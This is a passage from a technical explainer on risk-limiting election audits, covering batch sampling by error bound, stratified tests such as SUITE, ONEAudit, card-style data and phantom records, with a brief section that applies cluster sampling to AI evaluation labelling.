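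### Drawing whole batches by the error they could hide

Some voting systems report a subtotal for each batch but no usable record of each card. Auditors can then draw whole batches, count them by hand and compare the subtotals, and here the relevant size is the largest error that a batch could contain. If a batch has n_b cards, with v_w reported votes for the winner and v_l for the loser, the worst case is that every card was really a vote for the loser. The error would then have inflated the winner's lead by

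u_b = n_b + v_w − v_l

votes. The auditors draw batches in proportion to u_b. Lindeman, McBurnett and colleagues (2018), in *Next Steps for the Colorado Risk-Limiting Audit (CORLA) Program*, show how the inverse-probability estimator then applies. Let U be the sum of the bounds and e_b the error that a hand count finds. Dividing e_b by its selection probability, u_b/U, gives U times e_b/u_b, a ratio that auditors call the taint. The total error therefore equals U times the average taint over repeated draws. No taint can exceed 1, which rules out the runaway estimate of 16,000 votes in the example above. Without such a bound, one unsampled batch could hold any amount of error.

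A small error in a small batch can still produce a relatively large taint. In a 2008 audit in Santa Cruz County, California, a one-vote error in a batch of 20 ballots gave a taint of 0.036, five times that of a four-vote error in a batch of 448. The audit would have had to expand if the taint had reached 0.047.

Aslam, Popa and Rivest, in *On Auditing Elections When Precincts Have Different Sizes*, worked out how many draws are enough to find at least one bad batch. If errors reversed the result, the affected batches must have bounds that add up to at least the winner's lead, M. Each draw therefore hits one of them with probability at least M/U, and n draws all miss with probability at most (1 − M/U)ⁿ. Setting this equal to the risk α gives

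n = ln α / ln(1 − M/U)

This holds however a cheat spreads the false votes, even if the cheat knows the selection probabilities. In a variant, the auditors decide separately whether to audit each precinct, choosing it with probability 1 − α^(u_b/M). The chance of missing a set of bad precincts depends only on the sum of their bounds, so the cheat gains nothing by choosing one large precinct over two small ones with the same total bound. This variant also suits overlapping contests, because the auditors can give each precinct the highest probability that any of its contests requires.

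Aslam and colleagues tested the methods on precinct sizes from a 2004 Ohio congressional district with 315,540 votes in 640 precincts, which ranged from 132 to 1,637 votes. They assumed a 1% margin, an 8% risk and a cheat who would alter no more than 20% of any precinct's votes. A formula for equal precincts gives a sample of 93. With the real sizes, a uniform sample of 93 would detect a stolen election with a probability of only 67%, because seven large precincts could contain all the altered votes. A uniform sample would need 193 precincts, with 95,155 votes on average, to raise this probability to 92%. Sampling in proportion to the bounds takes about 100 draws, which on average select 92 different precincts with 50,402 votes, 47% fewer votes than the uniform sample.

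These figures depend heavily on the 20% assumption. With the worst-case bound u_b and only two candidates, the Ohio audit would need about 254 draws instead of 100. Hall, Miratrix and colleagues (2009), in *Implementing Risk-Limiting Post-Election Audits in California*, call limits like the 20% one "neither reasonable nor defensible", and point to Humboldt County, where a voting system dropped a batch of 197 ballots. They also object to methods designed only to find at least one error, because a hand count of paper ballots nearly always turns up some small discrepancy. A risk-limiting audit has to judge whether the errors are large enough to matter.

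Hall and colleagues made no such assumption in their own audits, which had a lenient risk limit of 25%, and still had fewer ballots to count. In Santa Cruz they counted 7,105 ballots, where a simple random sample of batches would have required 13,017 on average. Some batches there could have held errors worth up to 49% of the margin, so it was important not to miss them. For a county-wide measure in Marin, they expected to count 3,424 ballots, compared with 4,941 under the method they had used in Yolo County.

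The Yolo method is a form of stratification by size. The auditors put the 11 smallest batches in their own stratum, left it unsampled, and assumed that each batch in it contained its maximum error, which used up only 0.04% of the margin. They then drew a simple random sample from the other 103. The 31% saving in Marin is therefore relative to a design that already made some use of size. The two audits also used different statistical tests, which may account for part of the difference.

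Sampling by error bound can require counting more votes than necessary. Aslam and colleagues give an example with three precincts of 60, 40 and 20 votes, error bounds of 30, 20 and 10, and a margin of 30. At a 5% risk, making five draws by error bound would mean counting an average of 105 of the 120 votes. The optimal plan averages 76 and always skips the middle precinct, because any fraud large enough to change the outcome must involve either the largest or the smallest. But computing such a plan is practical only for up to about a dozen precincts.

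### Why counting whole batches is expensive

Drawing a batch in proportion to its error bound gives an audit about as much protection as drawing a single card. Under the simpler bound of two votes per card, U is twice the number of cards, so M/U is half the diluted margin and the formula for n is the same as for single cards in a comparison audit. At a 5% margin and a 10% risk limit, 91 draws without an error are enough in both cases. That means checking 91 single cards or, if the drawn batches average 500 cards, counting up to 45,500 cards, or somewhat fewer if some batches are drawn twice. At the 46 cents per ballot that Santa Cruz paid in 2008, counting 45,500 cards would cost about $21,000.

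*Sublinear Risk-Limiting Audits from Direct Ballot Selection and Statistical Ballot Manifests* (2026) gives the general rule that, when whole batches are counted, the number of cards to count grows in proportion to B/m, where m is the margin and B is the average size of a batch drawn with probability proportional to its size (712.5 cards in the five precincts). The number for ballot polling grows with 1/m², so, leaving constants aside, counting batches takes fewer cards only if the margin is below 1/B, or 0.2% for batches of 500. This fits Lindeman and colleagues' report that batch comparison was generally less efficient than polling in California. Smaller batches reduce the work, and Stark's ONEAudit method avoids most of it by comparing single cards with batch averages.

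Counting whole batches has a practical advantage. Verified Voting's *Risk-Limiting Audit Methods* (2020), a chart for election officials, notes that auditors open relatively few containers. They also don't have to find a particular card in a stack.

Sampling whole batches is also inefficient for estimating a rate, because cards from the same place resemble one another. Karov and Naor (2023), in *New Algorithms and Applications for Risk-Limiting Audits*, warn that auditors cannot treat batches as random groups of ballots, because neighbourhoods vote differently and one faulty count can put many errors into the same batch. Suppose a candidate has 50% of the vote overall, and the share varies between batches with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points. Counting every card in one randomly drawn batch of 500 then gives an estimate with a standard error of 10 points, the same as counting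 25 cards drawn at random from the whole contest.

### Clustered items in an AI evaluation

Evaluation items often come in clusters, such as several questions about one document or the replies in one long conversation. If a team labels questions drawn at random from the whole pool, it has to read a new document for almost every label.

Suppose the pool consists of long reports with 30 to 200 questions each, and the tested model answers 20% of all the questions wrongly. The team draws k documents in proportion to their number of questions and then m questions at random from each. Every question has an equal chance of being drawn, by the same cancellation as with boxes and cards, so the plain average of the labels estimates the error rate. If the team instead drew documents with equal chances, the plain average could be wrong. For example, if half of the documents had 30 questions each and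 a 10% error rate, and the other half had 170 questions each and a 30% error rate, the average would be 20%, but the true rate over all questions would be 27%.

The total variance of the outcomes, p(1 − p), splits into a part between documents and a part within them, just as it did for strata. Let ρ be the share between documents. Then the variance of the estimate is very nearly

V = p(1 − p) × [ρ/k + (1 − ρ)/(km)] = p(1 − p)/(km) × [1 + (m − 1)ρ]

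The last bracket is the penalty for clustering, which survey statisticians call the design effect. Large differences between documents make the estimate less precise here because the sample covers only some of them, whereas stratified sampling gains precision from large differences between groups because it samples every group.

Let ρ be 0.3, so the error rates of individual documents have a standard deviation of 22 percentage points. Reading a document takes ten minutes and judging an answer takes two. The team wants a 95% interval of plus or minus 3 percentage points.

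| Questions per document | Design effect | Labels | Documents | Hours of work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 | 683 | 683 | 137 |
| 3 | 1.6 | 1,095 | 365 | 97 |
| 10 | 3.7 | 2,530 | 253 | 127 |

Using three questions per document instead of one requires 60% more labels but takes 29% less time. The number that takes the least time is about √[(10/2) × (1 − ρ)/ρ], or 3.4. The team has to guess ρ beforehand, but a rough guess is good enough, because any number of questions from two to five takes at most 104 hours. The team would need at least 205 documents however many questions it used from each, since the term ρ/k does not shrink as m grows.

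The serious mistake is to ignore the clusters when reporting the result. Treating the 2,530 labels in the last row as independent would give a margin of plus or minus 1.6 points, when the true margin is plus or minus 3 points.

Conversations are different because judging a reply usually requires reading everything before it. Labelling only some of the replies therefore saves little time, and the team might as well label them all. If the team draws conversations in proportion to their number of replies, the estimate is the average of the drawn conversations' harmful shares. No share can exceed 1, so a short conversation cannot distort the estimate as precinct E did. It could if the team measured size in words, because a conversation with very short replies can have few words but many harmful replies.

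Drawing conversations in proportion to their length also means reading more replies. If half of the conversations have 5 replies and half have 45, the average conversation has 25 replies, but the average conversation drawn this way has 41. When reading time is the main constraint, giving every conversation an equal chance and using a ratio estimate (harmful replies divided by all replies in the sample) may do just as well, as it did for the five precincts.

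## How election audits use strata, and what it costs them

Most election auditors who stratify do so for legal or practical reasons rather than for precision. California requires each county to draw its own audit sample independently (Spertus, Sridhar and Stark, *Sequential Stratified Inference for the Mean*, 2024), so the counties are the strata in any contest that crosses a county line. Counties may also have different equipment. According to Ottoboni and colleagues, counties with about 98% of Colorado's voters could match each paper ballot to its cast vote record in 2018, and the remaining counties could not. The first group could run comparison audits, but the second could only run ballot polling. Sampling in-person and late postal ballots separately also lets auditors start on the in-person ballots while officials are still counting the postal ones.

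These are constraints, and there is no particular reason to expect them to reduce the number of ballots an audit must check, because a county with old scanners doesn't necessarily vote differently from its neighbours.

Auditors can also group ballots by expected vote share to reduce the sample they need. As with failure rates, this helps much only if the groups differ a lot. If the winner has 80% of the vote in one half of a contest and 30% in the other, proportional allocation removes only a quarter of the variance. A stratified audit also needs a more complicated test, which can cancel the gain.

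### Every way the result could be wrong

An overstatement is an error that makes the winner's lead look larger than it was. A reported result is wrong if the overstatements minus any errors in the other direction equal or exceed the reported lead. Auditors test that total directly with a simple random sample, but with a stratified sample they have to consider how the total might divide among the strata.

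In a contest with 20,000 cards, 10,000 in each of two counties, suppose the reported lead is 1,000 votes. If the result is wrong, all 1,000 votes of error might come from county A, or 500 might come from each county. County A might also have overstated the lead by 1,400 votes while county B understated it by 400. Each division of the error gives the observed sample a different probability. The auditors don't know which division to test, so they have to reject all of them.

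SUITE does this as follows. The auditors first assume one division of the error. In each county, they test whether the overstatement could be as large as its assumed share, a test that Lindeman and colleagues also describe in their proposal for Colorado. The test gives a P-value, which is small if the sample would be surprising under that assumption. The auditors combine the P-values of the two counties, p_A and p_B, with a formula from the statistician Ronald Fisher:

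χ = −2 × (ln p_A + ln p_B)

The auditors compare χ with a chi-square distribution with four degrees of freedom, two per stratum. This gives a combined P-value of q × (1 − ln q), where q = p_A × p_B. They repeat the calculation for every division that adds up to the lead, and may stop only if the largest combined P-value is at or below the risk limit.

The table shows a simplified version for the two counties. Each county has compared 94 randomly drawn cards with their records and found no errors. One misread card can add at most two votes to the lead, so if a county's overstatement is e votes, the chance of finding no errors in 94 draws is at most (1 − e/20,000)⁹⁴.

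| Assumed overstatement, A / B | p_A | p_B | p_A × p_B | Fisher's combined P-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 / 500 | 0.093 | 0.093 | 0.0086 | 0.049 |
| 800 / 200 | 0.022 | 0.389 | 0.0084 | 0.048 |
| 1,000 / 0 | 0.008 | 1 | 0.0081 | 0.047 |
| 1,400 / −400 | 0.001 | 1 | 0.0011 | 0.009 |

The even division is the hardest to reject. After 188 clean cards its P-value is just below 0.05, so the audit can stop there at a 5% risk limit. A simple random sample from all 20,000 cards would need 119.

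With two strata, checking every division of the error between them is manageable. A county cannot contain more error than its cards allow, which limits the range of divisions to check. As county A's assumed share of the error grows, p_A falls and p_B rises, so their values at the two ends of a short interval bound their values in between. This lets auditors check that they have not missed a worse division between the points they calculated.

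SUITE also lets auditors use a different test in each stratum, which is why it was a good fit for Colorado. Ordinary ballot polling only has to establish which candidate has more votes, but in SUITE's ballot-polling stratum, auditors have to test whether the lead exceeds a certain number of votes. The test depends on how many ballots in the stratum have a vote for either candidate, which the auditors don't know, so SUITE uses whichever number makes the evidence weakest.

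Ottoboni and colleagues simulated a SUITE audit of a contest with 110,000 ballots, 9.1% of them in counties without usable records, a diluted margin of 1.8% and a 10% risk limit. They drew 700 ballots from the counties with records and 500, or 42% of the sample, from the others. These 1,200 ballots were enough to confirm a correct result in 94% of 10,000 simulations. A comparison audit of the whole contest would need 263 ballots if it found no errors, and ballot polling would need about 14,000 on average. SUITE therefore required far fewer ballots than polling everywhere, but the few counties without records still raised the workload more than fourfold.

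The increase in sample size was smaller in a second example, which had 2 million ballots, 5% of them without records, and a margin of about 20%. At a 5% risk limit, SUITE needed 58 ballots, including 15 from the counties without records, while a full comparison audit would have needed 31.

### Multiplying the evidence

In the two-county example, nearly all of the extra work comes from Fisher's formula. The counties sample independently, so the chance that both samples are clean is p_A × p_B. With 60 cards from each county, this product is at most 0.048, however the error is divided between the counties. If the auditors were willing to count every ballot after finding a single error, they could use the product as the measure of risk, and 120 cards would be enough, only one more than a simple random sample needs.

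Real audits have to tolerate a few errors, so the measure of evidence must be able to fall as well as rise. Spertus and Stark (2022), in *Sweeter than SUITE*, do this by treating the sample as a series of bets. Spertus, Sridhar and Stark develop the idea further in their 2024 method, last revised in March 2026.

Each card gets a value X between 0 and 1. In a ballot-polling audit with two candidates, X is 1 for a vote for the reported winner, 0 for a vote for the loser and ½ for anything else, so the reported winner really won if the average over all cards is above ½. A wrong result means an average of ½ or less, and many combinations of stratum averages would produce that. For one such combination, let η be the assumed average in a stratum. The auditors start with an imaginary stake of 1 in that stratum and, after each card, multiply it by

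1 + λ × (X − η)

where λ is the size of the bet, which they choose before looking at the card. If the true average is no higher than η, the stake does not grow on average, and the chance that it ever reaches 20 is at most 1 in 20. Draws in different strata are independent, so the auditors can multiply the stakes together. At a 5% risk limit, they reject the assumed combination when the product reaches 20. They can stop the audit once they have rejected every combination, and they may check after every card without weakening the guarantee.

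Stakes of 4 and 5 in two strata are therefore enough to reject a combination. A simpler method calculates a separate lower confidence bound for each stratum and adds the bounds, but each stake then has to pass about 40, because both bounds have to hold at once. Fisher's formula, applied to the reciprocals of the stakes, requires a product of about 115. Freestone, Leung and Vukcevic (2026), in *Risk-Limiting Audits for Parliamentary Majorities*, describe multiplication as uniformly more efficient than combining such P-values. This also follows from the formula above, since q × (1 − ln q) is larger than q when q is below 1.

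An unhelpful stratum can do more damage to the combined result under multiplication than under Fisher's formula, because a stake can shrink almost to zero, whereas a P-value cannot exceed 1. The stake shrinks when an assumed combination is wrong overall but right about one stratum, because each further card from that stratum tends to lose money. Spertus and Stark simulated comparison audits with a reported margin of 10%, a true margin of 5% and a 10% risk limit. With one of their tests and proportional sampling, the audit needed 1,702 cards on average. When they stopped counting cards from a stratum once the evidence there pointed the wrong way, it needed 443. With their best test, this rule made hardly any difference overall, and it sometimes dropped a stratum too early and stalled the audit.

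Spertus and colleagues let the bets depend on the combination under test. They divided the possible combinations into bands and chose separate bets for each band. Their first set of simulations used two strata of 200 cards each, and every card matched its record. The winner's share ranged from 51% to 75%, and the strata had either equal shares or shares 50 percentage points apart. With a single band, the audits reached the cap of 400 cards. The average number of cards examined fell to 240 with three bands, 92 with ten, 57 with a hundred and 55 with five hundred. Computing time rose from 0.3 seconds to 99 seconds, a small increase given how many fewer ballots the audits examined.

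The second set of simulations covered ballot polling, with about 4,000 cards in two equal strata and a 5% risk limit. Across 1,000 simulated audits of each contest, multiplying the stakes nearly always required fewer cards than adding separate bounds. The exception was a betting rule that did not depend on which combination was being tested. The smallest samples came from bets that used the true vote shares, which real auditors would not know.

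### How much work the strata add or save

Spertus and colleagues also compare their method with unstratified sampling, because a method can beat other stratified tests even when stratifying wasn't worthwhile. They use an idealised population where every card in a stratum has the same value. The table applies their formulas to two equal strata with an overall average of 0.55, at a 5% risk limit, for auditors who place the best possible bets.

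| Stratum averages | Simple random sample | Stratified, quickest stratum for each combination | Stratified, alternating draws |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 and 0.50 | 33 | 64 | 33 |
| 0.80 and 0.30 | 147 | 64 | 45 |

The third column is for a test that draws from whichever stratum would let it reject a given combination sooner. Some combinations need 32 cards from the first stratum and others need 32 from the second, so the auditors must retrieve 64 in all. Alternating between the strata avoids this duplication. With either rule, stratifying saves many cards when the strata are far apart, as with the variance formulas for estimating a rate. When they are close together, stratifying here takes at least as many cards as not stratifying.

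Using many strata can greatly increase the number of ballots an audit must examine. Spertus and Stark simulated a ballot-polling audit of the 2020 presidential election in California, with all 58 counties as strata, a 5% risk limit and at least ten cards from each county. The audit needed 70,580 ballots to have about a 90% chance of stopping, including 17,067 from Los Angeles County and 13 from tiny Alpine County. Stark (2023) estimates in *ONEAudit* that unstratified ballot polling of the same contest would need about 72 cards on average.

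Stratification cannot account for all of that thousandfold difference. Spertus and Stark chose a test that a laptop could compute for 58 strata in 3.5 seconds, but the test is weak for ballot polling. They expect that a comparison audit, or one that combines comparison with polling, would need far fewer ballots. Still, the minimum of ten cards per stratum alone requires 580 cards, about eight times the unstratified total of 72. The election was not close statewide, and a sample of 72 cards would usually include none from Alpine.

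A similar test can greatly reduce the work when the overall result can be right even if some groups' results are wrong. Freestone and colleagues treat each seat in a parliament as a separate contest. Suppose a party has reportedly won five seats and needs three for a majority. The majority is false only if at least three of the five results are wrong, so auditors can multiply the stakes from the three seats with the weakest evidence. They stop when the product is large enough, even if no seat has enough evidence alone. In simulations, some of them based on India's 2014 election, this cut the number of ballots auditors had to check by a factor of up to almost a thousand, compared with confirming every seat the party had reportedly won.

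### ONEAudit: using batch totals without stratifying

Auditors no longer have to stratify because a contest used mixed equipment. The total overstatement is the sum of the recorded votes minus the sum of the true votes, so any set of card records with the same sum has the same total overstatement, even if auditors made the records up. Stark's ONEAudit therefore assigns each card that has no record from the voting system the average reported vote of its batch. Auditors can then draw one simple random sample from the whole contest, compare each sampled card with its real or assigned record, and test the differences.

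Stark's example has 20,000 cards, with votes coded as 1 for Alice, −1 for Bob and 0 for neither. Half the cards came by post and have their own records, which show 5,000 votes for Alice, 4,000 for Bob and 1,000 blanks. The other half came from ten precincts with 1,000 cards each. Alice won five precincts by 900 to 100 and lost the other five by the same score. She leads by 1,000 votes overall, a diluted margin of 5%.

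Every card from a precinct that Alice won gets a record of 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8. If the paper shows a vote for Alice, the difference is 0.8 − 1 = −0.2, and if it shows a vote for Bob, the difference is 0.8 + 1 = 1.8. The differences average 0.9 × (−0.2) + 0.1 × 1.8 = 0 over the precinct, as they should when the reported total is right. In the precincts that Bob won, the record is −0.8 and the differences are the same with the signs reversed.

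The table gives approximate sample sizes at a 5% risk limit when the reported results are correct. The last column is for precincts that split 990 to 10.

| Method | Precincts split 900 to 100 | Precincts split 990 to 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Comparing whole batches | 7,250 | 5,300 |
| Ballot polling | 2,300 | 2,300 |
| ONEAudit | 800 | 170 |
| A real record for every card | 125 | 125 |

ONEAudit achieves much of what stratifying by precinct would achieve, and the variance shows why. Consider only the precinct cards. Alice and Bob are tied there overall, so the variance of the votes is 1. The precinct averages are 0.8 and −0.8, which gives a variance between precincts of 0.8² = 0.64 and leaves 0.36 within them. Subtracting each precinct's average from its cards removes the 0.64 and leaves the 0.36:

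variance of the differences = Σ W_b × S_b²

where W_b is the share of cards in batch b and S_b² is the variance of the votes within it. This is also the variance that remains when auditors stratify by precinct with proportional allocation, which fixes how many cards come from each precinct. With ONEAudit the sample may contain too many cards from Alice's precincts, but this does not matter, because the auditors measure each card against its own precinct's average.

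ONEAudit does better than stratification on the postal cards, because a correct record for each card leaves no variance. Over all 20,000 cards, the variance falls from 0.95 to 0.18 when the precincts split 900 to 100, and to 0.02 when they split 990 to 10. The sample sizes fall by less, partly because any comparison audit has to sample some cards even when every difference is zero.

The batch totals can be wrong without invalidating the audit, as long as they add up to the reported result. Errors in them appear as differences between the paper and the assigned records. The audit still depends on a reliable count of the cards in the ballot manifest.

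The gain disappears if vote shares are the same in every batch, because subtracting the same number from every card leaves the variance unchanged. For California's 2020 presidential contest, using precinct totals, Stark estimates about 70 cards for ONEAudit and 72 for ballot polling. In Georgia's 2022 contest for secretary of state, ONEAudit would have needed 1,380 cards and ballot polling only 700. Stark attributes the Georgia result to the choice of statistical test and expects a better test to bring ONEAudit down to 700 or fewer. Comparing whole batches would take far more cards than either method, about 26,700 in California and 103,300 in Georgia.

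*Dice, but don't slice* (Spertus, Glazer and Stark, 2025) compares audits with and without strata in 16 simulated contests. Stratification increased the sample size in all 16, by about 25% on average. Each contest had 10,000 cards with their own records in one stratum and 10,000 cards in ten batches in the other. The comparison used the best bets for both designs and a 5% risk limit. With a winner's share of 55% and no differences between strata or batches, the audit needed 327 cards without strata and 407 with them. When votes differed greatly across strata and batches, it needed 216 cards without strata and 273 with them.

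Once auditors have subtracted the averages, every batch with a correct total has the same average difference, zero. Stratification then has no variance between strata to remove, but auditors still have to reject every way of dividing an error among the strata. Strata could help if they separated accurate batches from very inaccurate ones. Spertus and colleagues did not simulate this case, and they argue that auditors who suspected such large errors should probably investigate them directly. They conclude that legal requirements are the only remaining reason to stratify a ONEAudit.

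Improving the betting rule helped much more than using strata. San Francisco's 2024 mayoral election involved about 1.6 million cards. Of these, 216,286 came from precincts and had no record linked to the individual card, because the system omits that link to protect voters' privacy. With an earlier betting rule, 80% of simulated audits finished after checking at most 192 cards. With the best of the new rules, 80% finished within 111.

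### Comparing the methods on Kalamazoo's ballots

In 2018, Kalamazoo, Michigan, used SUITE in a pilot audit of the governor's race. The city had 5,294 ballots with usable records and 22,372 without. Auditors drew 8 from the first group and found no errors. They drew 32 from the second group: 23 for Gretchen Whitmer, the reported winner, 8 for Bill Schuette and 1 for another candidate. Researchers later applied newer methods to the same 40 ballots. The measured risk in the table is the lowest risk limit at which the audit could have stopped with these ballots.

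| Method | Measured risk |
|---|---|
| SUITE | 0.037 |
| Newer tests in each stratum, Fisher's formula | 0.022 |
| The same newer tests, evidence multiplied | 0.003 |
| ONEAudit | 0.020 |

The second and third figures are from Spertus and Stark. Stark later gives 0.018 for the second, presumably from a revised calculation. Better tests within the strata reduced the risk by about 40%, and replacing Fisher's formula with multiplication reduced it by another factor of seven. The formula for two strata predicts a difference of about this size, since 0.003 × (1 − ln 0.003) is 0.020. The test used within the strata also mattered a great deal. With the test from the 58-county simulation, the measured risk was 0.084 when Spertus and Stark multiplied the evidence and 0.291 when they used Fisher's formula.

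Stark points out that the ONEAudit figure is only an illustration, because the calculation assumes a simple random sample and Kalamazoo drew a stratified one. The city happened to sample about 0.15% of one group and 0.14% of the other, so the mix of ballots was close to what a simple random sample would contain on average. Even so, the risk guarantee does not formally apply. The figure is also an average over 100,000 random orderings of the ballots, and in a tenth of them the measured risk was 0.032 or higher.

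When Stark applied ONEAudit to Kalamazoo, he also had no precinct totals for the 22,372 ballots without records, so he gave them all the same average, which removes none of the variation among them. Precinct totals might have lowered the measured risk if voting differed enough between the city's precincts.

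## When an audit's own records are wrong

The stratified audits described so far assume that auditors know which county, precinct or box each ballot card is in, and how many cards each group holds. But some of the records that save auditors the most work come from the voting system they are auditing. A single fault in that system could change the reported result and keep the affected cards out of the sample.

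### What card-style data save

Card-style data are records of which contests appear on which ballot card. An American election can include dozens of contests, and many, such as a school board race, appear on only a few of the cards. Auditors who don't know which cards include a contest have to draw from all the cards. As Glazer, Spertus and Stark explain in *More style, less work* (2020), auditing a contest that appears on a fraction f of the cards then takes roughly 1/f times as many draws. In San Mateo County, California, only 687 of 399,591 registered voters were eligible to vote on one 2018 ballot measure, so drawing from all the cards would multiply the number of draws by almost 600.

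In their main example, 10,000 voters each cast a one-card ballot. A large contest is on every card and a small one is on 1,000 of them. The winner leads by 10% in both, with 5,500 votes to 4,500 in the large contest and 550 to 450 in the small one. At a 5% risk limit, a comparison audit of the large contest needs 64 cards. The small contest's lead of 100 votes is only 1% of all 10,000 cards, so confirming it takes 721 draws from the whole pile. (This is more than ten times 64 because Glazer and colleagues assume that one record in 1,000 overstates the lead by a vote, and these errors use up more of a 1% margin.)

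With card-style data, the auditors draw the 64 cards for the large contest. About six of these also contain the small contest. The auditors then draw 58 more from the cards that list the small contest, for a total of about 122 instead of 721.

The saving grows when a ballot has several cards, because each contest is then on a smaller share of the cards. Without the data, the audit needs 1,712 cards when each ballot has two and 9,775 when each has five. With the data, it needs at most 128 in either case, or for any other number of cards per ballot.

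The auditors must also be able to use one card for several contests while keeping each contest's sample random. They can do this by giving every card a random number. To audit a contest with a sample of 64 cards, they take the 64 lowest-numbered cards that contain it. Each contest's sample is then a simple random sample of its own cards, and the samples overlap as much as possible.

Card-style data in effect divide the cards into two strata for each contest, and the auditors draw the whole sample from the cards listed as containing the contest. If the data are right, Neyman allocation would do the same, because cards without the contest have no votes in it and so no variation.

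*Stylish Risk-Limiting Audits in Practice* (Glazer, Spertus and Stark, 2023) estimates how much card-style data would have reduced the work of auditing every contest in two general elections in Orange County, California, at a 5% risk limit. Without that data, auditing all the contests would have required counting essentially every card by hand in both years.

| | 2020 | 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Contests | 181 | 214 |
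| Cards cast | 3,094,308 | 1,989,416 |
| Cards to check, records without errors | 20,112 | 62,251 |
| Cards to check, one one-vote error per 1,000 records | 37,996 | 119,814 |
| Cards to check without errors, leaving out margins of 0.5% or less | 9,228 | 11,053 |

A few very close contests account for much of the work. In 2020, two candidates for a school board seat tied at 1,805 votes each, which requires a full count of that contest. With card-style data, auditors have to count only 4,164 cards, but without it they would have to search all three million to find them. In 2022, another school board contest, with a margin of 0.03%, required checking 21,772 of its 23,512 cards.

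These are calculations from past records, and the county did not run the audits. Glazer and colleagues treat statewide contests as if they took place only in Orange County, and they assume that auditors can match every card to its record, which might require rescanning the cards from polling places. Even so, the numbers compare well with the county's existing hand tally, which state law requires for about 1% of precincts. The county counted 53,163 cards for that tally in 2020 and 51,346 in 2022, and the tally does not provide evidence of who won.

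### How the voting system can hide cards

Officials could produce card-style data by sorting the cards by hand, but this is expensive. When people vote by precinct, the cards are already partly sorted, since everyone in a precinct may have the same ballot. This doesn't hold when ballots have several cards, or when people from many precincts vote at one centre. Glazer and colleagues therefore expect most card-style data to come from the cast vote records. If a card's record lists a contest, even with no selection, auditors assume that the card contains that contest.

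A faulty or compromised system could violate this assumption. Suppose the small contest really has 450 votes for Alice and 550 for Bob. The system leaves the contest off the records of 200 cards with votes for Bob, but records the other 800 votes correctly. It then reports that Alice won by 450 to 350. Auditors who draw only from the 800 cards that list the contest will find that every card matches its record, so they will confirm the wrong winner however many cards they check.

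### Scoring a missing card as the worst case

*Limiting Risk by Turning Manifest Phantoms into Evil Zombies* (Bañuelos and Stark, 2012) proposed a safeguard, and *Sets of Half-Average Nulls Generate Risk-Limiting Audits* (Stark, 2020) adapted it to card-style data.

1. Officials use pollbook signatures, counts of returned postal ballots and similar evidence to find an upper bound, N, on the number of cards that contain the contest. This bound must not come from the voting system.
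2. They count the cast vote records that list the contest. If there are more than N, they stop and investigate. If there are fewer, they add "phantom" records, which show no vote, until there are N.
3. The auditors draw from the N records at random and look for the matching cards.
4. If a card is there and contains the contest, they compare it with its record as usual. If the card is missing, lacks the contest or belongs to a phantom record, they treat it as a vote for the reported loser.

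The resulting error depends on what the record shows. If it shows a vote for the reported winner, replacing that with a vote for the loser lowers the lead by two votes. If it shows no vote, as a phantom does, the lead falls by one. If it already shows a vote for the loser, nothing changes. Bañuelos and Stark's original version counts every card that auditors cannot find as a two-vote error. In a ballot-polling audit, they count such a card as a vote for every losing candidate, although no valid ballot could look like that.

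The safeguard catches the fraud against Bob. Officials know from the pollbooks that up to 1,000 cards contain the contest, so they add 200 phantoms to the 800 records. Each draw now has a one-in-five chance of hitting a phantom, which counts as a one-vote error. A clean audit would need 62 draws, and the chance that none of them hits a phantom is about one in a million.

The system could falsely list the contest on 200 cards that don't contain it, to bring the number of records to 1,000 and avoid the phantoms. The table shows that this doesn't help, even if the system also records false votes for Alice on those cards. Bob's true lead is 100 votes in every case.

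| What the system does besides hiding 200 Bob cards | Alice's reported lead | True error in the lead | Total error if auditors drew every record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 100 | 200 | 200 × 1 = 200 |
| Lists 200 other cards with no vote | 100 | 200 | 200 × 1 = 200 |
| Lists 200 other cards with votes for Alice | 300 | 400 | 200 × 2 = 400 |

The same reasoning covers every case. Because there are at least as many records as real cards, each hidden card can be paired with a phantom or with a record that has no suitable card. The auditors score the missing card as a vote for the loser, which is at least as bad for the reported winner as whatever the hidden card shows. The total error they sample from is therefore never smaller than the true error. If the reported winner lost, the errors add up to at least the reported lead, and the test has at most its usual chance of missing this, so the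 risk limit holds even though the auditors never find the hidden cards.

Auditors have to assume the worst only about the ballots they draw and can't find. Bañuelos and Stark were surprised that auditors don't have to assume it about every missing ballot in advance and reduce the margin accordingly.

### What record errors cost

When the reported winner did win, errors in the records make the audit longer. At a 10% margin and a 5% risk limit, the comparison test in the example above needs about 62 draws if it finds no errors, and each one-vote error adds about 14. A missing card whose record shows a vote for the winner is a two-vote error, which adds about 68 draws.

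Phantoms have the same effect as real errors. The table varies the number of phantoms in a contest with up to 1,000 cards and a correct lead of 100 votes. The last column is for an alternative method by Fuller, Harrison and Russell, who subtract one vote from the lead for each card that might be unlisted and then draw only from the real records.

| Phantom records | Draws if auditors score phantoms when drawn | Draws if they reduce the lead beforehand |
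|---|---|---|
| 0 | 62 | 62 |
| 10 | 72 | 68 |
| 30 | 105 | 86 |
| 50 | 196 | 118 |
| 80 | full count | 286 |

With 80 phantoms, every 100 draws include eight of them on average. Those eight add about 109 draws to the requirement, so the audit never reaches it. This is a weakness of the test, which works best when errors are rare, rather than of the records. Reducing the lead beforehand avoids the problem as long as the possible shortfall is smaller than the lead. Unlike scoring each missing card, though, it doesn't deal with cards that are in the wrong place when the total is right.

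A loose upper bound also adds work. If officials know only that 1,080 people could have voted in the contest, the audit must add a phantom ballot for each of the 80 who stayed at home, and it may end in a full count even though no record is wrong. Good pollbook records may matter as much as accurate scanners in small contests.

### Wrong batch sizes

The ballot manifest can also be wrong, even when officials compile it themselves. Bañuelos and Stark mention that a few ballots from one precinct sometimes end up with those of another, which makes the counts for both precincts wrong. If auditors then randomly select the 142nd ballot in a batch that holds only 140, they can again score the missing ballot as the worst case. The two misplaced ballots can never be selected, but the two empty positions can, and they count at least as heavily against the reported winner as those ballots would have.

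This works only if auditors look for a ballot in a particular position. If they pick the batch from the manifest and then take a random ballot from the box, as in the card-cutting method described earlier, they will always find one, so they won't notice a wrong batch size unless they also count the ballots.

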